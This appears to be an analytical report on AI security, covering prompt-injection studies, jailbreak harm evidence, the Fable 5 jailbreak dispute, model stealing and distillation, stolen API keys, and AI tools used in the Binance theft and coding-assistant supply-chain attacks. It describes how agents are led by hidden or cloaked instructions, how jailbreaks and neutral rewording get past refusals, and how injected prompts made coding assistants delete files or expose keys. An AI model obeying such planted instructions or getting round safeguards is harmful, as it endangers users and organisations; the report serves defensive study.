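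*Prompt Injection Experiment* (2026) used decoy pages on a personal website. For 11 days in April, the pages carried one of three hidden instructions, chosen at random, which asked visiting agents to send a request back to the site. The site logged 59 requests, of which 11 were set-up tests. A request alone does not prove that a model obeyed, because an ordinary crawler may follow any address it finds in a page's code. A case therefore counted as fully confirmed only if the request identified both the instruction and the agent.

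### What web scans miss

A scan of Common Crawl would miss several of the most serious known attacks because they would arrive in private email or documents, which Common Crawl does not contain. EchoLeak, for example, needed only an email. Gavish warns that an attacker can plant instructions in any of the data or tools that Google's Workspace assistant uses, sometimes without the user typing anything. Check Point Research also relays reports of phishing emails with invisible text meant to mislead AI filters.

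The scans also miss most social media, because Common Crawl skips pages that require a login and sites that disallow crawlers. Google has seen injections on social media and plans a separate study. Site owners who object most strongly to AI may be among those who disallow crawlers, so the scans could undercount protective instructions as well as malicious ones.

A site can also show an instruction only to visitors it identifies as AI agents and show everyone else, including Common Crawl, a clean page. Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect this. Criminals who want to stay unnoticed have an obvious reason to hide instructions this way, while site owners making a protest have little reason to do so.

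The most serious gap in these scans is probably unfamiliar wording. Both large scans began with known phrases, many of which tell a model to ignore its earlier instructions. Khodayari and colleagues found that 99% of the instructions tried to replace the model's task directly, but their choice of phrases made that result likely. A planted instruction can instead resemble an ordinary message, as the EchoLeak email did, or a routine step in the agent's work. It can also be in another language or inside an image. Skilled attackers have the most reason to avoid familiar phrases, so the instructions found so far may be crude partly because of how researchers searched.

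The share of pages that contain an instruction also differs from the share of visits in which an agent encounters one. Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates among the 10,000 most popular sites, so an agent that mostly reads well-known sites would encounter fewer instructions than average. But the scammers behind the $3 licence filled their page with search terms to attract anyone looking for that code library. An agent searching for it would have a far higher chance than one in 124,000 of encountering a planted instruction. Any estimate of yearly exposure therefore has to start from the pages that agents read.

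## When a forbidden answer leads to harm

A jailbreak harms people only if someone acts on the answer. The answer has to be correct and give the user something they could not easily have found in a textbook, through a search engine or from a weaker model. The user also needs the skill, materials and determination to act on it. Most testers record only whether the model answered, so attack success rates show little about whether harm would follow.

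### Whether the answer is correct

Few people can tell whether a forbidden answer would work, and outside testers rarely have a version of the model without safety training for comparison. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, 1,000 school maths problems and some harder competition maths. They made Meta's Llama 3.1 models refuse questions on these subjects through either a system prompt or further training.

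For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team relied on the model's own safety training and reworded maths problems to be about bombs or drug dealing. To rule out confusion from the strange wording, they also rewrote each problem to be about things like unicorns and magic potions, and kept only the problems the model could solve in that form.

The team then tried eight jailbreaks and measured how much accuracy each one cost:

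tax = (*B* − *J*) / *B*

Here *B* is the share of questions the original model answered correctly, and *J* is the share of correct answers among the replies that got past the refusal. A refusal therefore does not count as a wrong answer.

The loss of accuracy varied widely. In a method called PAIR, one language model keeps rewriting a request until another answers it. On school maths, PAIR reduced the 70-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy by 91%, from 94% of the problems to about 8% of those it answered. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, PAIR and a similar method got an answer more than 99% of the time, and no jailbreak reduced accuracy by more than 26%. Methods with similar success rates at getting answers often reduced accuracy by very different amounts. The loss was not smaller for larger models or greater for harder problems.

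Some methods barely reduced accuracy. Two of them, adding a contrary instruction to the system prompt and retraining the model, removed refusals that the team itself had installed, so they are a poor guide to attacks on a hosted model. Ordinary customers can use a third, which fills the prompt with examples of the wanted behaviour. It preserved most of the Llama model's accuracy, but when a system prompt forbade biosecurity questions, it got past the refusal on fewer than 20% of them.

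An attacker would choose the method that works best overall, so the 91% figure is too high a measure of the protection. Other researchers tested a single jailbreak on agents and found little loss of ability. But wrong answers can be hard to spot. In one of the team's examples, a jailbroken model explained its reasoning in detail and arrived at 7 kilograms when the correct answer was 20. A programmer can run faulty code, see it fail and ask again, whereas someone following faulty laboratory instructions might lose weeks before noticing.

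### Hacking help that needs no jailbreak

People who want help with one step of a break-in may not need a jailbreak. Lukošiūtė and Swanda wrote 100 requests based on MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of techniques that real attackers have used. Each request had one version that stated the malicious purpose and another that described the task neutrally and in technical detail, as a working programmer might. Some of the neutral versions added a simple pretext, such as a claim that the user was a system administrator.

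Lukošiūtė and Swanda gave three leading models of the time both versions, along with requests from two existing benchmarks, and ran everything five times. A program checked the answers to the neutral versions by looking for expected terms or running the model's code in an isolated environment.

| Share of requests | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench hacking requests answered | 8% | 13% | 34% |
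| CyberSecEval 2 requests answered | 50% | 45% | 60% |
| New requests answered, purpose stated | 64% | 68% | 81% |
| New requests answered, neutral wording | 93% | 99% | 90% |
| New requests answered correctly, neutral wording | 55% | 52% | 33% |

HarmBench's requests are openly criminal, so a tester who used only those would have concluded that Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost never helped hackers. Refusals explain few of the wrong answers in the last row, because GPT-4 answered nearly everything and got about half of it wrong.

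Many of the neutral requests have innocent uses, so the high compliance rates do not mean that the models' safety training failed 90% of the time or more. For example, people wipe disks beyond recovery to protect their privacy as well as to destroy evidence. Refusing such requests would frustrate many legitimate users. Lukošiūtė and Swanda conclude that refusals cannot prevent this kind of misuse, because that would require more information about who is asking. A provider can learn more about a customer by looking at their requests together. Anthropic keeps customer data for 30 days with Fable 5, partly to investigate jailbreaks after they happen.

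Lukošiūtė and Swanda judged the risk from this kind of help to be moderate. The help sped up techniques that attackers already knew, but did not let them attack many more targets at once or turn complete beginners into hackers. The test left out the first entry into a network and movement between machines, and scoring answers by matching terms can misjudge valid ones.

The models tested are also out of date, and Lukošiūtė and Swanda expected accuracy to rise. In June 2026, Anthropic described Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than "all but the most skilled human security experts". An assistant that capable could do much more than speed up familiar work, so the moderate rating does not apply to it.

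### What developers caught attackers doing

Lukošiūtė and Swanda tested simple questions because developers had reported that attackers asked such questions. In threat reports from 2024 and January 2025, OpenAI and Google described hackers, some working for governments, who used ordinary chat assistants to research victims, write phishing messages and basic scripts, fix faulty code, and look into how malware avoids detection. In January 2025, Check Point also reported evidence that a ransomware group was writing code with AI tools. According to Lukošiūtė and Swanda, the typical misuse was a plain exchange of questions and answers, with no attempt to build an autonomous hacking agent. That is much closer to the neutral requests they tested than to the elaborate attacks in jailbreak research.

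These reports give a minimum estimate of misuse. A developer can report only what it notices on its own service, and misuse that looks like routine programming is hard to notice. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also warn that developers will see less misuse if attackers switch to open-weight models.

The reports are also weak evidence of harm because difficulty with these tasks may not have been what limited the attackers. Phishing emails are an example. Cormac Herley argued in 2012 that some scammers deliberately write implausible emails so that only the most gullible people reply and they waste no time on the rest. Better prose would not help those scammers, but it could help someone trying to fool one particular employee.

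### A laboratory trial with novices

Biology provides the most direct test of whether people can use what a model tells them. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet but no AI. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The safety classifiers were turned off so that participants didn't have to get past them, which meant the trial measured the steps that come after a successful jailbreak.

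Over eight weeks, participants worked alone in a real laboratory on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they made was a common research tool. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

The main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) did so, compared with 5 of the 76 (6.6%) without it, a difference well within chance.

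However, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without, but only nine people finished in total. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial with so few successes would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting that effect.

Other results favour the AI group slightly. In cell culture, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. More of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison, but it is still a reason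 not to read the main result as proof that AI was useless.

In the chat logs, the models gave workable step-by-step directions for growing cells but often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. This may explain what went wrong, since novices would have had trouble spotting the errors. Participants who used AI more did no better at cell culture. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because much laboratory work is easier to copy from a video than from text.

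The trial was in some ways easier than a real attack would be, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project. But they could work only during four-hour sessions and had to stop after eight weeks, which made it harder in other ways.

The trial does not show what novices could do with the models of late 2026. Participants did most of the work with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 became available only in the trial's last few weeks. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2. Hong and colleagues point out that newer biology tools already make fewer errors with DNA sequences, which were one of the main obstacles in the trial, and that people are getting better at using AI. They warn against treating their result as a worst case for frontier models. The result is also limited to novices.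 A trained biologist might gain more from the same model, because they can recognise a bad answer and ask a better question, although they would also need less help.

### The dispute over Fable 5

In June 2026, a disagreement over whether a jailbreak had given anyone a new ability became a national security matter. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, and two separate jailbreak claims followed within days.

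SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots and publicly claimed to have obtained useful information on subjects including hacking, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic replied that Pliny had only coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, a known weakness of nearly all language models, and had not bypassed the separate classifiers that guard against the most serious risks. The company disputed that all the outputs came from Fable 5 and said the genuine ones contained only general information already in public sources. It also reviewed recent usage and found no sign that anyone had got dangerous material past the safeguards.

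Amazon's researchers made the other claim privately. Their technique led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic describes the request as an ordinary one to find and fix flaws in a program. Anthropic tested other models and reports that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, found the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the same exploit code, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

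Anthropic says Fable 5 should have blocked such a routine request because its classifiers have a deliberate safety margin. They block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic says Amazon's finding falls within this margin, unlike jailbreaks that unlock one dangerous ability or a whole class of them. A wide margin makes the product safer, but it also gives testers more harmless requests that they can count as successful jailbreaks if they get through.

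Several outsiders agreed with Anthropic. CyberScoop reported that dozens of security experts had signed an open letter asking the government to free the model. One signatory, Katie Moussouris, was the only outside expert known to have seen Amazon's report. The blogger thezvi drew on her public response in *The Once And Future Fable #3* to argue that there had been no jailbreak, because the code was artificial and Fable 5 did no better on it than older models.

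The comparison with weaker models is good evidence that these particular answers gave an attacker nothing new, but it is less informative about the technique itself. If the test code contained only simple flaws, strong and weak models would both find them, and the result would not show what the technique might have produced on harder code. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities unique to its strongest models, but it had a strong interest in that conclusion.

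Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of the Commerce Department's order of 12 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter gave no basis for the restrictions, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story in News Times. Bloomberg published the letter itself four days later, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog.

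Other sources link the order to Amazon's finding. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak and had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis of the order. On 30 June it wrote more carefully that the order "came after the government became aware" of Amazon's report.

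*The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) gives a fuller account, based partly on two people familiar with Amazon. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He did so that day and added that he was also worried about the hacking abilities of other companies' models. The next day the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models, and the Commerce Department set a 90-minute deadline.

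Officials described their reasons differently. One told Fox Business that Anthropic's reaction to the government's concerns had led to the controls (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of releasing the model (S&P Global, 2026). He would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns. Both accounts could be true if the call prompted the evaluation, although that would have left about a day to carry it out.

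Amazon's finding therefore probably started the events that led to the order, but the government has not given it as the official reason. Neither Anthropic's statements nor Kessler's reported testimony connects Pliny's claim to the order.

When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Anthropic, researchers from that centre tested both Fable 5's original safeguards and the new ones and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. The classifier that Anthropic added to block Amazon's jailbreak also interrupts legitimate programmers more often during harmless coding and debugging, even though the jailbreak may never have helped an attacker.

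## Copied models and stolen access

Some attacks hurt the companies that sell hosted models. A competitor may copy a model that was expensive to train, and a thief may use a model at a paying customer's expense. Researchers worked out how to copy hosted models years before any language model provider accused a competitor of doing so.

### Exact copies of simple models

In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) copied models from two online services, one run by Amazon and the other by BigML. Customers uploaded data, such as records of past loans, and the service trained a model on it to make predictions about new cases. BigML also let customers charge other people for these predictions.

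Logistic regression, a common type of model, multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and turns the total into a probability. A model with *d* inputs therefore has *d* + 1 unknown numbers. The services gave probabilities to many decimal places, so each answer supplied one equation in those unknowns, and about *d* + 1 answers determined the whole model. Decision trees, which reach a prediction through a series of questions about the inputs, required a slower method.

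The researchers copied four models, using between 650 and 4,013 queries and taking between 70 seconds and 35 minutes for each. The copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. At BigML's minimum prices, 4,013 queries would have cost between about 40 cents and $20, depending on the attacker's subscription. When a model returned only its prediction, without a probability, the researchers could still make copies that were more than 99% accurate, but some of these took up to 100 times as many queries.

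As in the attack on MetaMind that same year, the researchers attacked models they had trained in their own accounts. The method also does not extend to large language models, which have far more unknown parameters and accept only tokens as input, so an attacker can't probe them with arbitrary values.

### One layer of a production model

Eight years later, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered an exact piece of some commercial language models. They relied on a fact about a model's last step, which turns an internal list of *h* numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The model does this by multiplying the list by a table of weights, *W*:

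scores = *W* × (internal list)

The number *h* is the model's width, which is usually much smaller than the vocabulary. For example, suppose a model has a width of two and a vocabulary of three words. If its internal numbers are *a* and *b*, the three scores might be *a*, *b* and *a* + *b*. Plotted as points in three-dimensional space, these scores all lie on one flat plane, because the third is always the sum of the first two. Someone who saw only the scores could work out from this that the model's width was two.

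Likewise, the scores of a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a width of 4,096 always lie in a 4,096-dimensional part of a 100,000-dimensional space. The dimension of that part is the width, and its position determines *W*, but only up to a change of coordinates.

Carlini and colleagues tested this on five OpenAI models, with the company's permission.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the layer |
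|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct. The team recovered the whole layer for ada and babbage, but chose not to do so for the other models to protect their weights. The team then deleted the data.

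The attack reveals nothing about the earlier layers, which do most of the model's computation. The researchers saw no obvious way to extend the attack to those layers, because the steps between layers are not simple multiplications. They also saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer. They left open whether attacks like theirs threaten a provider more than distillation does, in which an attacker trains a new model on the original model's answers.

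Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, discovered the same weakness independently. OpenAI had asked Carlini's team not to publish the width of gpt-3.5-turbo, but Finlayson's team estimated it at about 4,096 for under $1,000 and published the figure. They suggested that providers might leave the leak open, because customers could use it to check which model they were getting and whether the provider had changed it without notice.

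Google and OpenAI restricted their APIs in response to the attack described in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). According to the accompanying blog post of the same name, Carlini's team had the idea in 2020 but saw no use for it until October 2023, when they realised it would work on the APIs behind products such as ChatGPT. They told the affected companies in December. Google changed its API after the usual 90 days, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both limited requests that combined two settings, one that made chosen tokens more likely and one that showed token probabilities. Carlini and colleagues had found the attack ten times cheaper with both settings available, so the change made it more expensive but still possible. Anthropic had never offered the first setting, and its models were not vulnerable.

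APIs that show probabilities still reveal small technical facts. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues used the probabilities from a single request to identify the number format a model uses in its calculations. They found that OpenAI had switched to a more compact format between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

### Copies made from ordinary answers

Distillation requires only a large number of a strong model's answers, not a mathematical leak. It produces a model that behaves approximately like the original but may have nothing in common with it internally. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The substitute that researchers trained to attack MetaMind's digit classifier was a rough copy of this kind.

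Carlini's team wrote in a 2024 post that distilling someone else's model had generally seemed no cheaper than training one from scratch, but several companies appear to have concluded otherwise. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, and 150,000, or about 1%, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

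That averages about 700 exchanges per account, which might not look odd for one busy customer. Anthropic does not sell access in China, so the developers went through resellers that spread requests over many accounts. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns by their repetitive prompts and traced them through internet addresses and other account data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

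Outsiders cannot check those records, and Anthropic used the announcement to argue for chip export controls, which would also hold back its competitors. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately respond to requests for comment, Babu reported in *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic*. Lichtenberg (2026), writing in Fortune, described the accusation as part of a long-running debate over the line between fraud and standard industry practice.

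Anthropic's later figures were much larger. In June, it told US senators that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges since April, according to Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026). By September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) put Alibaba's total for May to July at over 151 million exchanges. The two periods overlap, so the figures should not be added together.

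| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

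Anthropic also accused SenseTime of buying records of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax of running a reseller through a shell company to collect such records, but gave no totals for either.

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much training data a company obtained, because some of the traffic came from the companies' own customers. According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as coming from its own model, Kimi. It kept at least some of these exchanges for training. The requests included private material, such as one engineer's working passwords for several Chinese companies, and the customers had no way of knowing that Anthropic was receiving it. Anyone testing Kimi for jailbreaks during those ten days might have been attacking Claude without realising it.

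Other American developers have made similar complaints. OpenAI told US lawmakers in February 2026 that it had seen signs of "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models", according to a news item on MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. Anthropic notes that Google published a report on distillation attacks earlier in the year.

In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, and called distillation the core of these companies' strategy. At least one detail is wrong. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but those models came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek could only have used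 them later.

The Chinese government denies the accusations. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the Ministry of Commerce's first response, which addressed claims about Moonshot's Kimi K3, in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. CSET points out that the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while also arguing that distillation was widespread in both countries. In September, the ministry repeated that distillation was a neutral and common technique (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The Foreign Ministry called the claims unfounded (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*).

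In June, Alibaba had not replied to a request for comment from the state-run Global Times. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, who also described distillation as common practice and said the allegations were meant to hold China back. He may be right about both, but neither point rebuts the charge that companies used fake accounts and stolen cards to get the answers.

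The losses are hard to estimate. ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Accused of AI Model Theft by Anthropic, Shares Drop* (2026) cites Bloomberg for the claim that American developers lose billions of dollars a year. Any such figure depends on how many users of the cheaper Chinese models would otherwise have paid for American ones, which nobody knows. It also depends on how much distillation improved the Chinese models. Anthropic reports that its own experiments produced a significant improvement with fewer exchanges than these companies collected. But as EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes, neither Anthropic nor the agencies measured how much of China's AI progress came from distillation.

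### Stolen keys

Anyone who has a customer's API key can send requests to the model, and the provider bills that customer. Using stolen keys this way is called LLMjacking, a term that Hackread's *Microsoft Disrupts Storm-2139 for LLMjacking and Azure AI Exploitation* explains.

Microsoft noticed in July 2024 that somebody was using its customers' keys to generate illicit content through its Azure OpenAI service. It sued ten unidentified people that December, according to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*. The thieves had collected keys exposed on public websites rather than breaking into Microsoft, as Microsoft's lawyer Steven Masada explained in The Hacker News' *Microsoft Exposes LLMjacking Cybercriminals Behind Azure AI Abuse Scheme* (2025).

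In February 2025, Microsoft amended the lawsuit to name four people in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam as alleged developers of the group's tools. According to a summary by the law firm Akin, *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*, Microsoft accused the group, which it calls Storm-2139, of producing sexual images of celebrities without their consent. The complaint also describes a version of the software built for Google's cloud, with what appeared to be stolen Google keys.

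The group ran this as a business. Microsoft divides its members into creators who wrote the software, providers who supplied it to others, and users who made the images. According to a news story on CISO2CISO, they combined stolen keys with jailbreaks because a key alone does not remove a model's safeguards. A stolen key makes a jailbreak less risky for the attacker, because the abuse appears under the key owner's name and a ban would cut off the owner instead.

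TechRadar's *Microsoft names cybercriminals who created explicit deepfakes* reports that Microsoft obtained a temporary restraining order, seized a web domain and had the group's code removed from GitHub. Shutting down the tools required no change to the model. Customers can also reduce the risk by keeping keys out of public code and cancelling any that leak.

More recently, thieves have used stolen access for other crimes. Anthropic describes extortionists, suspected affiliates of a group called ShinyHunters, who stole AI keys during break-ins at several companies and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Resellers that supply Chinese developers also open accounts with stolen cards and use legitimate companies' keys, so some customers may unknowingly have paid for a competitor's training data.

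Losses to the owners of stolen keys are poorly documented. CISO2CISO describes the costs as often large but gives no figures, and the press accounts of Microsoft's lawsuit focus on the images. A spending limit might keep losses small, but a customer without one could receive a very large bill before noticing the theft.

### What providers could change

Researchers differed from competitors in what they extracted and how they got access, not in sending fewer requests. Finding the width of gpt-3.5-turbo took up to 40 million queries, more than twice the traffic in Anthropic's February report, but those queries were tiny, cost a few hundred dollars in total and yielded one number. The competitors distilling Anthropic's models wanted long answers about programming and reasoning, which are useful in themselves, and they needed fake accounts because Anthropic would not have sold them access.

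They also experimented much as researchers do. Anthropic says one developer sent more than 12,000 requests, each trying a different way to obtain Claude's private reasoning. Most failed, but the developer then used the successful ones in a larger campaign. Real attackers therefore adapted their methods, but they looked for whatever worked and did not need an exact solution.

Google and OpenAI could limit the mathematical leak by restricting a combination of settings that most customers don't need. They can't restrict distillation this way, because it uses the same answers that customers pay for. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group.

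Safeguards can still make a model less attractive to copy. Zhipu tried to distil the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Fable model but gave up because of its cyber safeguards, and switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's model. The safeguards protected Fable, but at least some of the copying moved to models with weaker ones. Anthropic has since made Claude's visible reasoning less useful for training, and it can require suspicious customers to prove their identity.

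The NSA, CISA and the FBI also recommend that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. This could reduce the value of stolen data without alerting the thief, but it would harm any legitimate customer the provider misidentified. Safety testers are at particular risk because they too send thousands of similar prompts. If a provider secretly altered its answers to them, they could publish an attack success rate that doesn't reflect the answers ordinary customers receive.

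## Attacks that reached victims through AI tools

Attackers can also use an AI tool against the organisation that uses it, and by late 2026 a few such attacks had done real damage. In the largest, hackers used an internal AI tool at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance to reach two engineers' computers. Nine days later, on 29 October 2026, they stole about $6.3 billion from the exchange.

### The Binance theft

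Binance published its findings on 3 November. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) gives the fullest account of them and, like Binance, refers to the engineers by letter.

The attack began in June, when Engineer A, who worked on Binance's wallets, clicked a malicious search advertisement and installed a tampered copy of Homebrew, a tool programmers use to install other software. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned what Engineer A and A's colleagues did.

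In September, somebody posing as a project director approached Engineer B through a genuine recruitment site. B was looking for a new job and went through interviews with a fake HR representative and chief executive. B then downloaded a coding "assignment" onto a work computer. It contained malware that replaced part of a development tool and let the attackers run commands on the machine. B's security software did not detect the malware.

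On 20 October, the attackers used B's computer and the internal AI tool to take over the computers of A and a third engineer, C. On A's computer they found a token that let its holder deploy programs on Binance's servers. On 29 October they logged on to C's computer, used A's credentials to deploy a program and ran a malicious script against the service that signs transfers from Binance's wallets.

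The first transfers began at 20:05 UTC, and within four minutes five wallets had sent out 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP. Transfers of other currencies followed. AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) reports that the last unauthorised transfer came nearly four hours after the first. Suspending withdrawals did not stop every transfer, and Binance had to build new procedures for revoking authorisations while the theft continued.

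Constantin (2026) reported in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* that Binance and others had frozen or intercepted around $2.85 billion of the stolen assets by 3 November. The thieves still held or had already laundered the remaining amount, about $3.45 billion. Binance has promised to cover its customers' losses, so it should bear most of the cost.

The FBI and the US Secret Service blame the Binance theft on TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). The FBI also holds the group responsible for stealing $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit in 2025 and nearly $300 million from KelpDAO in April 2026. North Korea denies the Binance theft. The attribution does not help establish what the AI tool did.

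### What the AI tool contributed

In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argued that the hack was new because the victim had AI, not because the attacker did. The other steps, including the poisoned software, the fake recruiter, the reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission, were all familiar to security engineers, and Segal said none of them required a model.

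Segal is right that people could have carried out those steps without AI, as hackers did for years, but the attackers may still have used it. A chatbot could have written the recruiter's messages, for example, and B would probably not have known. The fake HR representative also won B's trust by sharing a social media account with personal photos and videos. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, wonders whether AI generated them, but says this is unclear.

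It is also uncertain how the attackers used Binance's tool. Muncaster writes that they accessed it through B's computer, and Binance refers to "compromised internal AI tooling". These descriptions fit an indirect prompt injection, but they fit equally well with the attackers using B's login to give the tool a command it was designed to carry out. In the second case, the attackers would not have had to manipulate the model, so its score on an injection benchmark would have made no difference. After the theft, Binance rebuilt both the tool and its access controls, which suggests that the tool had more access than it needed.

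The theft might have happened without the AI tool. On 20 October the attackers controlled B's computer but had neither A's token nor access to C's machine. They had already tricked two engineers, and could have tried to trick A and C with messages from B's account. They had also spent five months on the operation and seemed in no hurry. Segal calls this the first large incident publicly known to involve a victim's own AI tools. If so, TraderTraitor stole $1.4 billion from Bybit without such help, as far as anyone has reported.

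On the other hand, each person the attackers had to deceive was another chance to get caught. Binance had caught the June infection, and says it stopped 57 suspected North Korean threats this year. The attackers reached two more machines through the AI tool without another fake interview or poisoned download, so they may have avoided the step most likely to expose them.

Once the attackers could sign transfers, the tool probably had little effect on how much they took, which depended on how much the wallets held and how quickly Binance could cut them off. The tool did affect whether they could sign transfers at all. If they had a 50% chance of doing so without it, the tool accounts for half of the expected loss, or about $3.15 billion. If that chance was 90%, it accounts for $630 million. The published evidence doesn't show which figure is closer.

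Binance itself may never know. Greig reports that its chief executive, Richard Teng, said the attackers had used a self-destruct mechanism that destroyed their tools and traces as they went. The investigation also relies on Binance's own records, and Binance has an interest in how people see its security. Press accounts of the same report differ on some details. Constantin describes a video call with the fake chief executive, while Muncaster quotes Binance as saying the second interview took place on "a popular social chat app".

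Several ordinary precautions could have stopped the theft, regardless of what the AI tool did. Segal recommends running a stranger's code only in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user can delete afterwards. B's malware would then have had nothing of value to reach. A narrower deployment permission would have made A's token much less useful. Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra told Muncaster that developers' laptops are among the hardest devices to lock down without hindering the developers' work.

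### Coding assistants in supply-chain attacks

In a software supply-chain attack, someone tampers with a program that other people install, so one break-in can reach thousands of machines. Coding assistants were involved in at least three such attacks in 2025 and early 2026.

| Target | How the attacker got in | What the AI tool did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q, July 2025 | Used an access token with too many permissions | Received a planted prompt to delete files and cloud resources | The code failed to run, according to Amazon |
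| Nx, August 2025 | Exploited a flawed automated workflow to steal a publishing token | Searched victims' computers for sensitive files | The attackers exposed thousands of passwords, keys and private code projects |
| Cline, February 2026 | Apparently planted instructions in the title of a bug report | Ran commands that opened a way to the publishing keys | About 4,000 downloads of an unauthorised release |

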